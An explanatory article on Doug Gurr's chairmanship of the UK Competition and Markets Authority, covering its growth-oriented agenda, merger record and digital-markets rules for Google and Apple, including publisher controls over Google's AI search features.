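# Doug Gurr and the CMA's pro-growth approach to digital markets and AI

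## Who is Doug Gurr, and what powers does the CMA have over large technology firms?

Doug Gurr chairs the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK body that reviews mergers, investigates markets and enforces competition and consumer law. He used to run Amazon's UK business. The government appointed him interim chair in January 2025, when it wanted regulators to do more for economic growth and the CMA had just gained new powers over the largest technology firms. In February 2026 it appointed him chair for a five-year term. Critics argue that the CMA under Gurr is too lenient with those firms, including on their AI businesses. Whether they are right depends partly on what the CMA has done and how much of it a chair can decide.

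The CMA is best known for reviewing mergers. It gives deals a short first review (phase 1), then examines the few that still look harmful in depth (phase 2), and it can block a deal or clear it on conditions. It can also open a market investigation, an in-depth inquiry into how a whole market works, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It pursues cartels and abuses of dominance, and since 2025 it has been able to rule on breaches of consumer law itself instead of taking the firm to court. According to the CMA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025*, it has about 1,130 staff, the Treasury funds it, the Department for Business and Trade sponsors it, and it answers to Parliament.

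It is a little hard to say how independent the CMA is meant to be. In a message to prospective members of its decision-making panel in the CMA's *Candidate Information Pack* (2026), ministers call the CMA independent and say in the next sentence that it has a crucial role in supporting the government's growth mission.

### How Gurr replaced Marcus Bokkerink

Marcus Bokkerink, a former Boston Consulting Group executive, had chaired the CMA since September 2022. On 21 January 2025 the government announced that he was stepping down and that Gurr would become interim chair. Its press release, *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025), credits Bokkerink with delivering on all five priorities he had set himself. Ministers named no failing on his part and talked instead about growth. Jonathan Reynolds, then Business Secretary, wanted regulators "supercharging the economy with pro-business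 decisions", and the change followed a meeting at which he and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had asked regulators to remove barriers to business. The Department for Business and Trade's written statement to Parliament the next day, *The Competition and Markets Authority* (2025), came closest to giving an official reason, saying that the transition would "enable a fresh strategic vision" at the CMA.

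Bokkerink formally resigned and Reynolds accepted the resignation, but few people outside government describe it that way. City AM's *Former Amazon boss to keep CMA chair* says he was "effectively ousted", and *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, reports a wide belief that ministers forced him out because they thought the CMA too interventionist. The CMA had ordered Meta to sell Giphy, a library of animated images, and in 2023 it blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard before approving a revised deal. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the UK "bad for business" over the Activision decision, as Jade-Ruyu Yan recounts in *Former Amazon Boss Takes Charge of UK Antitrust Strategy* (2026). The government's own words fit a removal over policy better than an ordinary resignation. When he left,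 Bokkerink warned against the CMA becoming "vulnerable to short term expediency or vested interests", and an MP later read that line back to his successor.

### Gurr's career

Gurr described his years at Amazon to MPs on the Business and Trade Committee on 24 February 2026 (*Appointment of Doug Gurr as Chair of the Competition and Markets Authority*, 2026). He joined in 2011 and spent a couple of years as de facto number two in the UK. He worked in China from 2014 to 2016, then returned as UK country manager until 2020. He recalled only one specific dealing with the CMA, its review of Amazon's minority stake in the delivery company Deliveroo. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, gave a longer list of cases involving Amazon and UK regulators. Most date from after Gurr left, but the CMA's predecessor ran an inquiry into Amazon's pricing rules in 2012 and 2013. Gurr told the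 committee that he sold his remaining Amazon shares when he became interim chair and has no financial link with the company.

Gurr has also been director of the Natural History Museum in London since December 2020. The government confirmed that he would keep that job while working at the CMA, as Yan reported in *Inside ex-Amazon Exec's Appointment to UK Competition Watchdog* (2026) at the end of March. By his own diary count, Gurr spends 40 hours a week on the museum and about 15 on the CMA.

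Gurr previously chaired the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The Charity Commission's *Trustees THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* dates his appointment there to 1 July 2022. He left in 2026 to take up his five-year term at the CMA, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute 'not yet satisfactory'*. The institute was advertising for a new chair in July 2026.

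Gurr's last year at the Alan Turing Institute was difficult. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to demand that defence and national security become a core of its work, and suggested changing its leadership to match. Gurr replied that the institute would step up that work, The Independent reported. The chief executive, Jean Innes, who like Gurr had worked at Amazon, stepped down the same year after reports of staff unrest. UKRI, the institute's public funder, then judged its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory" in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. By the end of November 2026, after Gurr had left, reviewers saw "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026). These problems do not seem to have counted against Gurr with Kyle,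 who by early 2026 was Business Secretary and put him forward as permanent chair of the CMA.

### The strategic market status regime

Since January 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act) has allowed the CMA to write rules for an individual firm, once it has decided that the firm is powerful enough in a digital activity to need them. The CMA does not first have to show that the firm has broken the law, as a regulator must when restraining a dominant firm under ordinary competition law, where the firm then usually appeals.

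Size is the first filter. Only a firm with annual turnover above £25 billion worldwide, or above £1 billion in the UK, can qualify. The CMA then opens an investigation into one digital activity of that firm, such as running a search engine, and has nine months to finish it, with up to three more for special reasons. Within that time it applies two legal tests, and the firm must meet both:

1. The firm has substantial and entrenched market power in the activity. The CMA has to look at least five years ahead here, so a lead that a new technology is about to wipe out should not count.
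2. The firm has a position of strategic significance. Any one of four things will do: great size or scale in the activity, a large number of other businesses that depend on it, the ability to carry its power over into other activities, or the ability to set the terms on which others do business.

A firm that meets both can receive strategic market status (SMS) in that activity for five years. The status covers only that activity, so a firm with SMS in search does not have it in cloud computing. Gurr told MPs that designation is "not, in itself, a presumption of harm". The firm does not have to change its conduct immediately, but designation itself requires it to report certain larger share purchases to the CMA before completing them.

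Once the CMA has designated a firm, it can impose a conduct requirement, a legally binding rule written for that one firm. The rule must be proportionate and serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. For example, it might require the firm to rank search results fairly. The CMA can also make a pro-competition intervention, which addresses the cause of a firm's market power. This requires a separate investigation, also nine months long, and can lead to an order as drastic as requiring the firm to sell part of its business.

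The CMA can take a softer approach by accepting commitments, which are changes the firm itself offers in place of a conduct requirement, as it did with Apple and Google over their app stores. The CMA can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking a conduct requirement or a pro-competition order without a reasonable excuse, and can add daily fines if the breach continues. Commitments of the kind Apple and Google gave carry no such penalty. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, called them "frankly legally meaningless". Gurr replied that they are quicker, that the CMA monitors them, and that if they fail "we come straight in with the next stage". That is a fair description of the law, but the next stage means consulting on a conduct requirement and imposing it, and fines become available only after that.

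The CMA had planned a Digital Markets Unit of 200 dedicated staff to do this work. By early 2026 the unit had 62, 16% fewer than when the regime began, according to freedom of information figures that Macfarlanes cites.

### Who takes the decisions

Gurr chairs the board. Sarah Cardell, the chief executive and a former competition lawyer, runs the organisation and was already there when he arrived. In November 2025 the board had eleven members, according to the CMA's (2025) information for board applicants: the interim chair, five other non-executives, Cardell and four executive directors. The board adopts the strategy and annual plan, within ministers' strategic steer, and decides where to open the next SMS investigation.

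A sub-committee, rather than the full board, decides each SMS case, and by law non-executives must form its majority. Its membership can change during a case. Katie Kapernaros replaced Martin Coleman on the sub-committee for Google's mobile platform in August 2026, as Declan Wraight reported in *CMA names new subcommittee member on Google mobile case after steering consultation* (2026). Gurr told MPs in February that he had sat on none of these sub-committees, but that no rule stopped him from doing so. The sub-committees have to take the board's steer into account, so he has some indirect influence on them.

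Gurr is kept further from decisions on phase 2 mergers and market investigations. The CMA's *Our governance* sets out that groups drawn from a panel of independent experts make these decisions independently of the board. "I am legally not permitted to have any involvement," Gurr told the committee. MPs still pressed him on why the CMA had blocked no mergers in 2025, although he had no vote in such cases.

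Much of the commentary about "Gurr's CMA" is therefore imprecise, since a sub-committee makes designations and a panel group decides whether to block a merger. Gurr told MPs that even the 4Ps, the CMA's reform programme for pace, predictability, proportionality and process, was Cardell's. Amber Darr, a competition law lecturer at the University of Manchester, told Yan that Gurr is "the face" of the watchdog and more a symbol of the government's change of direction than its cause. But a chair does help decide what the CMA looks at and how keen it is to intervene. That worries Tommaso Valletti, an economist at Imperial College Business School, who told Yan that stepping aside from individual cases "addresses narrow conflicts, not broader influence". Valletti's point is hard to test because there is little evidence of investigations that a board chose not to open.

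The chair may also gain influence. In early 2026 the Department for Business and Trade was consulting on abolishing the independent panel and running merger and market cases along the same lines as the SMS regime. Experts would still decide each case, but within a framework the board sets. Gurr, speaking for the board, welcomed the idea. He called the present system slow and hard to explain to foreign businesses, and objected that Parliament can question the CMA's board about decisions the board does not make. Maynard saw the proposal as a threat to independence and told Gurr that three large law firms, Linklaters, Slaughter and May and Ashurst, had questioned it. According to Macfarlanes, the CMA's response of 10 March backed most of the proposals but opposed a suggestion that ministers should have to approve changes to its main guidance.

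### The permanent appointment

Ministers choose the chair of the CMA, and the select committee only advises. An assessment panel sifted 27 applicants, interviewed at most five, and found only one appointable. The panel included Justin Basini, the CMA's senior independent director, who had by then served on the board with Gurr for a year. It is fairly normal for a board member to sit on such a panel, but a former CMA employee told Yan that it gives an interim chair who wants to stay "a huge inside track."

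At the hearing, Byrne asked whether Gurr would recuse himself if the CMA considered Amazon for SMS. Gurr said three times that he would take it case by case, and added that all the advice he had received so far was that he had no reason to recuse himself. Byrne replied that the perception would be a problem. Gurr conceded that it would be "challenging" for him to sit on a sub-committee in such a case.

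The MPs reported two days later, on 26 February, in *Pre-appointment hearing with the Government's preferred candidate* (2026). They concluded that Gurr "has the professional competence and independence required to be appointable", in the words that openDemocracy quotes, and that a field of one was "not the hallmark of a robust recruitment process". They also took what Byrne called the unusual step of adding a chapter of safeguards. It asked ministers to:

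- write into the strategic steer that the pursuit of growth must not lead to concentrated markets or harm consumers
- reaffirm the CMA's independence in individual decisions
- make clear that they expect rigorous use of the DMCC Act powers
- reconsider whether two days a week is enough for the job
- consider requiring Gurr to recuse himself from any decision on designating Amazon

The report came out at three in the afternoon. By ten the next morning, the department had confirmed Doug Gurr as the CMA's permanent chair (MLex, *Doug Gurr confirmed as UK competition regulator's permanent chair*, 2026), so the safeguards were not a condition of his appointment.

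Gurr dealt with part of the last one himself in March, when he wrote to the committee that he would step aside from the board's coming decision on cloud services, in which Amazon had a large stake, according to MLex's *Gurr to step aside from UK cloud market probe decision* (2026). A spokesperson for the department told Yan in early March, "We do not accept these criticisms," and added that the government had already reaffirmed the CMA's independence. The Secretary of State's formal reply to the MPs is dated 24 March, and the committee published it on 15 April as *Letter from the Secretary of State relating to the Committee's report* (2026). Macfarlanes thought ministers were unlikely to rewrite the steer, since a government generally issues only one per parliament.

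## How does Gurr connect competition enforcement with growth?

Gurr argues that business investment in the UK is low, and that more of it would make the economy more productive and so help it grow. Company boards prefer to invest where they can predict the rules, so in his view a competition regulator that decides quickly and predictably should attract more investment.

Gurr set out the link between competition enforcement and growth in *Competition that drives growth and investment* (2025), a CMA blog post published about a week after his appointment. He wrote that the UK had again had the lowest business investment in the G7. In February 2026, he told the Business and Trade Committee that he thought it had been lowest in each of the last 15 years. He bases his claim that regulation affects investment mostly on his own career. In his first keynote speech as chair, *Competition for growth*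 (2025), he recalled sitting at the table while companies made multi-billion-pound decisions about where to invest, and said that confidence in the regulatory environment weighed heavily. He told MPs that such investments can take 10 to 30 years to pay back, so a board that cannot work out the rules tends to wait.

Gurr's main example is Amazon's purchase of a 16% stake in Deliveroo, which he led, including the dealings with the CMA. The CMA's review took more than 18 months. In the keynote, he said the process "didn't feel very pacy", or very proportionate or predictable. The CMA cleared the deal, so Amazon and Deliveroo mostly lost time. The example reasonably illustrates the harm delay can do, but it covers only one deal and relies on the buyer's account.

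It is less clear that the CMA has been holding investment back. Yuan Yang, a Labour MP who joined the hearing from the Treasury Committee, asked whether it had played any part in the 15 bad years. Gurr replied that he was not the best person to comment on them. Alison Griffiths, a Conservative, pointed out that British financial technology attracts more inward investment than any other country's except America's and China's, under the same legal system as other British industries. Gurr gave part of the credit to open banking, a CMA initiative that opened banks' data to new competitors. Griffiths doubted that it was the main cause. If Gurr is right, his best example of a regulator attracting investment is a forceful intervention against large incumbents, the kind of action his critics want more of.

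### "Constrained optimisation"

Byrne asked Gurr what he would do about an investor who wanted to buy up hundreds of small firms and shut down future competition. Gurr, who started out as a mathematician, called this "a constrained optimisation problem". In such a problem you look for the largest possible amount of one thing, but only among the options that meet certain conditions. Write I for business investment, C for the level of competition and W for how well consumers are doing, with C₀ and W₀ for their levels today. Gurr's rule is then:

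maximise I, subject to C ≥ C₀ and W ≥ W₀

In the January 2025 blog post, Gurr described a looser version of this, which he called the CMA's "north star". He wanted the greatest possible investment while "respecting the absolute importance" of competition and consumer protection. At the hearing he set a firm condition that an investment must not reduce competition or harm consumers.

To see how the rule works, suppose three companies want to invest in Britain, each needs the CMA's help with an obstacle, and the CMA has staff to help only one this year.

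| Invented investment | Amount | Competition | Household bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broadband company buys its main rival and builds a new network | £900 million | Falls | Up £60 million a year |
| A foreign drug company opens a laboratory | £300 million | No change | No change |
| A new broadband company enters the market | £250 million | Rises | Down £40 million a year |

The rule rejects the £900 million deal, however large the investment, because the deal fails both conditions. The laboratory then ranks ahead of the new broadband company by £50 million. The broadband company would also give households a better deal every year, but the rule doesn't count that benefit, because the company had already met the conditions by doing no harm. The ranking matters only when the CMA lacks the staff to help both, but a regulator with limited staff has to make such choices all the time.

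Yang raised the same problem at the hearing. She asked Gurr whether, if he wanted to maximise investment without eroding competition or consumer protection, he thought today's levels were "the right fixed point". "No, I think we need to do more," he answered, so the formula does not capture everything he says he wants. On consumer protection, he gave the example of fake online reviews, where no website wanted to act alone and it took a regulator to make them all move. On competition, he had said earlier that the CMA should always ask whether it could do more, but he never said how to weigh an improvement in competition against more investment.

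It is also not a legal test. Read literally, Gurr's first condition is stricter than the merger law the CMA applies, which stops deals that *substantially* lessen competition.

### The steer, the 4Ps and the new strategy

The government's strategic steer is its published statement of the policy aims the CMA should have regard to. In the 2025 steer, quoted by Macfarlanes, the government asks the CMA to support the "overriding national priority" of economic growth. Gurr told MPs that a clear steer had arguably been missing before, and that without one the CMA risked having to invent its own, which he thought wrong and unfair on it. The steer does not determine the outcome of cases, and in May 2026 the business minister Kate Dearden (2026) said in a written answer to Parliament, *Competition and Markets Authority*, that the CMA has discretion to use its enforcement powers according to its own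 priorities.

The 4Ps programme is the part of this agenda that businesses notice most. Cardell announced it in late 2024, before Gurr arrived, and described it in detail in a speech to investors, *Harnessing competition to drive investment* (2025):

- **Pace:** the CMA aims to cut the talks that come before a formal merger review from about 70 working days to 40, and a straightforward phase 1 review from 35 to 25.
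- **Predictability:** it is rewriting its guidance on which deals it might investigate, and publishes roadmaps of what it may require of firms with SMS.
- **Proportionality:** it weighs the likely cost to business before starting new work on a market, and its orders expire after a fixed period unless there is a strong reason to keep them.
- **Process:** firms get more direct contact with the people who decide.

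Gurr said in his keynote that the CMA had made more than 75 changes under these headings by October 2025. For a simple merger, the two targets together save about 40 working days. They would have helped Amazon and Deliveroo less, because that case went to phase 2.

The programme covers proportionality as well as speed and clarity. Under proportionality, Cardell said that the CMA is more likely to investigate mergers that affect the UK specifically, since other countries' regulators may deal with the rest. That could be a sensible use of limited staff, but it also means that the CMA will leave some deals it would once have investigated to other regulators, and take them up only if those regulators don't.

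The CMA also set up a Growth and Investment Council of leaders from 12 business and investor groups. It first met in the week of Gurr's blog post. A parallel council includes consumer groups such as Which? and Consumer Scotland. Gurr told MPs that business is organised and easy to hear, while consumers' views can be harder to bring into discussions.

The CMA's strategy for 2026 to 2029 formally adopts much of Gurr's argument. Macfarlanes lists its five aims: effective competition, championing consumers, attracting investment and business confidence through regulation, helping government design policies that encourage competition, and putting UK interests first. In *Competition and scaling* (2026), Jessica Lennard, the CMA's chief strategy officer, described the end goal as economic growth and household prosperity. The advice to government is mostly about public procurement, on which central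 government spends £385 billion a year. Gurr says that young British companies often tell him they can sell abroad but cannot get a contract at home. He and Cardell wrote the foreword to the CMA's *Public procurement in the national interest*, published in September 2026. Gurr's argument is probably easiest to accept on procurement, because investment and competition would both rise if simpler purchasing rules let new firms in.

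### Replacing the independent panel

The government's plan to abolish the panel that decides phase 2 mergers and market investigations would be a bigger change than the 4Ps, because it needs a new law. In the Department for Business and Trade's consultation paper, *Refining our competition regime*, ministers wrote that the CMA had "emphatically answered this government's call" to regulators, but they still wanted to go further. One of their reasons, according to Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime*, was the accountability gap that Gurr had described to MPs. Sub-committees of the CMA's board would replace the panel groups, according to Linklaters' *Thirty-first Platypus post*.

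The new sub-committees would be like the ones that decide SMS cases, except that the government does not propose to require a minimum number of the board's non-executives on each, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *UK Government Consults on Sweeping Reforms to the Mergers and Markets Regimes*. The firm also expects that policies the CMA adopts at phase 1, such as stepping back from global mergers, could start to shape phase 2. At present a panel group can ignore whether the board wants more or fewer interventions, but the reform would give the board a way to bring about either.

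The consultation closed on 31 March 2026. On 13 May the government said it would introduce a Competition Reform Bill to make the change, as Jon Menon reported in *Overhaul of UK CMA's panel system outlined in Competition Reform Bill* (2026). It had still not published its formal response to the consultation, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*. The reform appears to have got no further, so the panel remains in charge of phase 2 for now.

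In July the government added separate proposals for cartel and abuse-of-dominance cases. Clifford Chance's *The UK government's proposed competition law reforms* (2026) warns that these could let officials who chose to open a case also sit on the panel that decides it, making it harder for them to change their minds.

### The merger record

A regulator can be predictable whether it is strict or lenient. Yang asked Gurr whether he was confusing "stable and predictable regulation with less enforcement", and he said no. His answer is easiest to check against merger decisions, because the CMA makes many of them each year and the outcomes are public.

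The CMA blocked one merger in 2024, none in 2025 and one in January 2026, when it stopped the catering company Aramark from buying its rival Entier. Gurr told MPs that four cases had gone through phase 2, and that the CMA had blocked one, cleared one with conditions and cleared two without conditions. "Those are very small numbers," he said, "so you should expect a degree of variance." If the CMA blocked one deal a year on average, and the cases were unrelated, it would still block none in about 37% of years.

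The zero for 2025 also omits the CMA's second decision on Spreadex's purchase of the betting company Sporting Index. The CMA had blocked the deal in 2024, had to decide on it again, and confirmed the block in September 2025. This suggests that the CMA had not stopped blocking mergers, though it was not a new prohibition. A panel group makes these decisions, so they are weak evidence about Gurr either way.

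The number of cases the CMA opens is more informative, because it is larger and the panel does not control it. Macfarlanes, writing near the end of the 2025–26 financial year, found that the CMA had opened fewer phase 1 cases than in any other year of the current merger regime. Phase 2 referrals were close to a record low, as was the number of deals where firms agreed remedies at phase 1 to avoid a referral. Gurr attributed the low numbers to how many deals companies do worldwide, saying that merger work is "very much demand driven".

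That can only be part of the explanation. Companies do not have to notify most UK mergers, so the number of cases also depends on which deals the CMA chooses to call in, and Cardell had said publicly that it would leave more global deals to others. Without a count of the deals the CMA could have reviewed but did not, nobody can say how much of the fall came from a quiet market and how much from policy, though the policy did shift towards fewer cases. Gurr's distinction between predictability and leniency is sound in principle, but the CMA seems to have become somewhat more lenient on mergers as well as more predictable.

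Gurr expected more cases in 2026, and the CMA has stayed active. It cleared Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros in August after an investigation (Maisie Grice, *Competition watchdog clears Paramount Warner Bros acquisition*, 2026). It has opened a review of a large energy deal (Law360, *CMA Probes E.ON's Acquisition Of Ovo Energy*). It has also warned that a completed merger of two retail co-operatives could harm competition in groceries and funerals (Law360, *CMA Raises Concerns Over Retail Co-Op Deal*). These cases are too few to show a trend.

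### Does lighter or faster enforcement raise investment?

There is little direct evidence on the link Gurr draws between competition enforcement and growth. The closest is a review of economic research that the CMA's own economists published in September 2025. Cardell's summary of it to investors was more cautious than Gurr's speeches. She said that unclear or burdensome regulation can put off venture capital investors, which supports Gurr's argument. She also said that market power from real efficiency may go along with higher investment, while market power from anti-competitive conduct is more likely to reduce it. She cited no study that measured how investment changes when a regulator reviews mergers faster or blocks fewer of them.

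The findings differ by type of foreign investment, which matters a lot for Gurr's argument. When a foreign company builds something new in a country, domestic investment and productivity tend to rise. When it buys an existing company, early research suggests that innovation spending rises mainly in the buyer's home country. Buying a company's shares does not itself count as business investment in the national statistics, so more lenient treatment of mergers could improve Britain's place in the G7 table only indirectly. Gurr's examples at the hearing were mostly of new investment, such as new research facilities and new competitors, but much of the 4Ps is about mergers.

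People who want tougher enforcement also appeal to growth. In May 2026 a group of businesses and campaigners wrote to Gurr, Cardell and two ministers asking for faster use of the DMCC Act. The Coalition for App Fairness published the letter as *An Open Letter to the UK Government* (2026). One signatory, the Balanced Economy Project, argued in *BEP Joins 17 Signatories Urging UK Government and CMA to Deliver* that "investment does not flow into markets that incumbents have locked up". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, takes the opposite view in its *Comments to United Kingdom's CMA Regarding Scale-ups and Competition Policy* (2025). It sees the Act as a heavy restriction on American technology firms and thinks some policies the CMA was considering would slow growth.

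The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-leaning think tank, tried to find out what businesses think. For its report *Bottleneck Britain*, which came out on 27 August 2026, the polling company Opinium surveyed 417 UK businesses online between 26 June and 3 July. IPPR's *Big tech market power holds us back* (2026) gives the main results:

- 79% were concerned that large technology companies use their dominance to limit competition.
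- As a group, they ranked those companies' market power as the second-biggest constraint on their growth, ahead of finance and talent.
- More than a third had decided in the past two years not to offer a product because a major technology company dominated the market.
- On average across three proposed competition measures, 72% said the measure would let them cut prices or improve their products.

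IPPR designed the questions, and Opinium included only businesses that rely heavily on large technology platforms or infrastructure, so the results do not describe British business in general. The 72% is also a guess by firms about policies that do not exist yet. The shelved products are better evidence because they are what firms say they did, and they are a kind of lost investment that Gurr's argument tends to leave out. IPPR also has evidence that supports Gurr's argument, having acknowledged in *Private roundtable*, about an earlier paper, that firms increasingly complain of uncertainty over competition enforcement.

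In its summary of *Bottleneck Britain*, IPPR blames senior politicians' lack of support for the law, not the law itself. It wants a new strategic steer that makes clear that bold, rapid enforcement is good for growth and puts lower barriers for new competitors ahead of "maximising inward investment from incumbents". This comes close to directly rejecting Gurr's formula. In the invented example, IPPR would help the new broadband company.

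Will Hayter, who leads the CMA's digital markets work, replied on 7 September in a speech, *On track* (2026). He welcomed much of the analysis and said that a new steer was a question for the government. He referred his audience to the Business Secretary's response in The Times the week before, and quoted the government's broader comment that it backs the CMA to use its tools "as robustly as it considers necessary". Hayter saw little to object to in a steer that asks the CMA to be swift, predictable, independent and proportionate, and he added that being proportionate "doesn't mean being timid".

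Gurr's main defence was that the CMA had published its plans and was now "doing exactly what we said we would do". That is a good answer to anyone who finds the CMA unpredictable, but it doesn't address IPPR's complaint that the CMA should be faster and bolder, because the plans themselves may have been too modest.

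## What has the CMA required of Google and Apple?

The CMA has written three binding rules, called conduct requirements, under the DMCC Act, and all three apply to Google's search business. It has also designated both Google and Apple in mobile platforms. By mid-November 2026 it had accepted commitments on mobile platforms but had not imposed a conduct requirement on either firm there. Apple was therefore under no conduct requirements more than a year after its designation.

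### The October 2025 designations

The CMA designated Google in general search and search advertising on 10 October 2025, for reasons set out in its *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025). Google handles more than 90% of general searches in the UK, and more than 200,000 UK firms together spent over £10 billion on its search advertising in a year. Bing, its largest traditional rival, has less than 5% of searches, and no traditional rival has grown much relative to Google for at least 15 years. The CMA put this down partly to Google's distribution agreements, which make it hard for others to reach users, and partly to its advantages in data and advertising. Google also owns Android and Chrome, through which many people get to a search engine.

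The law required the CMA to look at least five years ahead, so it had to decide whether AI assistants would soon weaken Google's position. ChatGPT received more than a billion queries in the UK in June 2025. But people use assistants for many things besides search, so the CMA counted only the queries for which an assistant used a search service to look something up. The 90% figure already includes those queries, which were still few compared with Google's. The CMA also expected Google to defend its position by adding AI to its own products, as it had begun to do.

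The designation covers AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries on Google's results page) and AI Mode (a separate tab in Google Search). It doesn't cover the Gemini assistant, Google's competitor to ChatGPT. The CMA found that Gemini uses Google Search results as one of many inputs and that some people use it much like a search engine. But it considered the evidence mixed and the market for AI assistants small and fast-changing. It would consult the public before bringing Gemini's search uses into the designation.

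The mobile designations followed on 22 October 2025, one for Apple and one for Google. They cover operating systems, app distribution, browsers and browser engines. Nearly every smartphone in the UK uses one of the two platforms, so a developer who wants to reach most customers has to deal with both firms.

### The mobile commitments

The CMA accepted commitments from Apple and Google on 10 February 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The tiger awakes*, and they took effect on 1 April. Both firms agreed to be more open about how they review apps and rank them in their stores, and about how they use developers' data. Apple also agreed to a process for developers to request access to functions in iPhone and iPad software, so that their products can work with it.

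In his September speech, Hayter said that developers had started using Apple's request process, but he did not say how many requests they had made or how many Apple had approved. He expected Apple's first annual report on the process by the end of the month, along with the first compliance data from both firms. In mid-November, *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*, the CMA's overview of this work, still listed the monitoring as a task and gave no results. Until there are figures on how many requests Apple grants, and how quickly, it's hard to tell whether the commitments have changed much.

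### The three binding rules on Google search

The CMA confirms that it imposed three rules on Google in June 2026, although reports differ on the number. *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (Wraight, 2026) counts two in its introduction and then lists three. The rules don't all start at the same time, which may add to the confusion.

| Rule | Date imposed | Google's deadline |
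|---|---|---|
| Publisher controls | 3 June 2026 | 3 December 2026, or 3 March 2027 for controls over single pages |
| Fair ranking | 17 June 2026 | 17 December 2026 |
| Data portability | 17 June 2026 | 17 September 2026 |

None of these deadlines had passed when Hayter described all three as "in place" on 7 September. Two had passed by 5 December, except for the deadline on page controls.

**Publisher controls.** A publisher that wants to appear in Google's results has to let Google's crawler, the program that collects web pages, read its site. Google can then use the same pages in its AI products, where a summary may answer a reader's question so fully that the reader never visits the site. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) lets a publisher accept the first use and refuse the second. It applies to three things Google might do with the pages:

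- **Training:** Google uses them, with a great deal of other text, to build an AI model.
- **Fine-tuning:** Google uses them to train an existing model further for a particular job, such as writing search summaries.
- **Grounding:** when someone asks a question, the model looks up relevant pages and bases its answer on them.

Publishers can refuse grounding in search for a single page or a whole section of a site. For example, a newspaper could keep its recipes out of AI Overviews and leave its news in. The controls also cover Google's AI products outside search, so a publisher can stop the Gemini assistant from using pages collected for search, even though Gemini is outside the designation. Google must not respond by ranking the publisher lower in ordinary results or displaying its pages differently there. It also must not evade a refusal by, say, paying another company to crawl the site.

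Google must also give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in its AI search features. It must explain how it uses that content and take reasonable steps to credit sources accurately and give readers a clear way to reach them.

The final rule is stricter than the January 2026 draft, which did not cover fine-tuning within search. Publishers warned that if they refused to let Google use their content for grounding, it could switch to fine-tuning. Google replied that a control over fine-tuning could make it worse at judging which pages are relevant, but the CMA thought that this risk could be limited and that the benefits outweighed it. Google also objected to page-level controls, arguing that it would have to constantly recrawl sites. It later accepted that they were feasible if it had nine months to build them.

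Publishers did not get everything they wanted. They cannot refuse AI Overviews while staying in AI Mode, and Google doesn't have to remove content it has already built into a model. Google can also still use open-source datasets, even if they contain pages that a publisher has withheld. Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI so that they could block the AI crawler. The CMA thought separate crawlers would work about as well as the controls, but it considered the controls more proportionate.

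The rule's biggest gap is that it does not make Google pay publishers, although it gives them something to bargain with. Some publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews are now too prominent for them to opt out. A newspaper that opts out alone loses its links in the summary, and Google can often answer the same question from a competitor's article. Opting out would put much more pressure on Google if many publishers did it together, or if one had material that nobody else could supply. The CMA has said that it will bring forward work on a "fair exchange of value" if needed. Theo Bamber, chief executive of the News Media Association, still called the measures a significant step towards a level playing field, in City AM's *Google hit with UK-first AI crackdown over publisher content*.

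Google has to report on its compliance every six months for the first year, and then annually if the CMA is generally satisfied. The reports must include data on how many publishers use each control, so take-up will be one of the first useful measures. Several respondents wanted an independent audit at the start. The CMA decided not to require one, but it can commission a report from an outside expert later.

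**Fair ranking.** Google must rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI Overviews. It has to tell businesses more about how ranking works, warn them of significant changes and give them a way to complain. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR* (2026) also requires Google to tell the CMA if 50 different publishers give Google feedback on a material change within 30 business days of its taking effect. A publisher that Google has manually removed from its index can use a separate process to settle the dispute.

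These procedures are easier to check than fairness itself. When a site loses visitors, outsiders can't tell whether Google treated it badly or a better page appeared. Google opposed parts of the package in its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026), arguing that some of the draft requirements would harm users, publishers and its ability to invest in the UK.

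**Data portability.** Users can have Google send their search data, free of charge, to another company they authorise. A travel site might use the data to suggest holidays, or a rewards company to offer discounts. Google already ran a voluntary tool for this in the UK, so the rule mainly stops it from withdrawing the tool and probably changes the least of the three. The CMA says UK users' rights now match those in the EU, although Steptoe considers the UK rule narrower than the EU's.

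### AI assistants on search choice screens

A fourth rule for Google search, on choice screens, is still a proposal. These screens ask people to pick a search provider instead of giving them a default. The CMA consulted on a first version of the rule in January 2026. On 23 September, the CMA (2026) published a revised version that would allow AI assistants such as ChatGPT on the screens if they met criteria, including technical and security requirements. Any provider on the screen would have to credit publishers fairly.

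People would see the choice screen when they first used an Android phone or opened Chrome, and then get a prompt once a year. EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026) reports that users could skip the yearly prompt but not the first screen. Google would assess applicants every six months and report its decisions to the CMA. No assistant has qualified yet.

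If more than 12 providers qualified, the five most popular would get a place and a random draw would fill the other seven. If 20 qualified, for example, each provider outside the top five would have a 7 in 15 chance of appearing. Users could open a longer list to find the rest, but many probably wouldn't, so a place in the top five would be valuable.

DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google on privacy, objects to how the CMA would choose those five. For the first six months, the CMA would measure popularity by downloads from Google's app store. DuckDuckGo points out that people download AI apps for many purposes besides search, so the measure could favour the large assistants. It says the share of users in France who chose it tripled once it reached the top five there.

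OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supports letting assistants in but doesn't want Google to have discretion over applications from Google's competitors. It has asked for clearer criteria and prompt oversight by the CMA. This seems reasonable, since Google would decide which firms could compete for its users.

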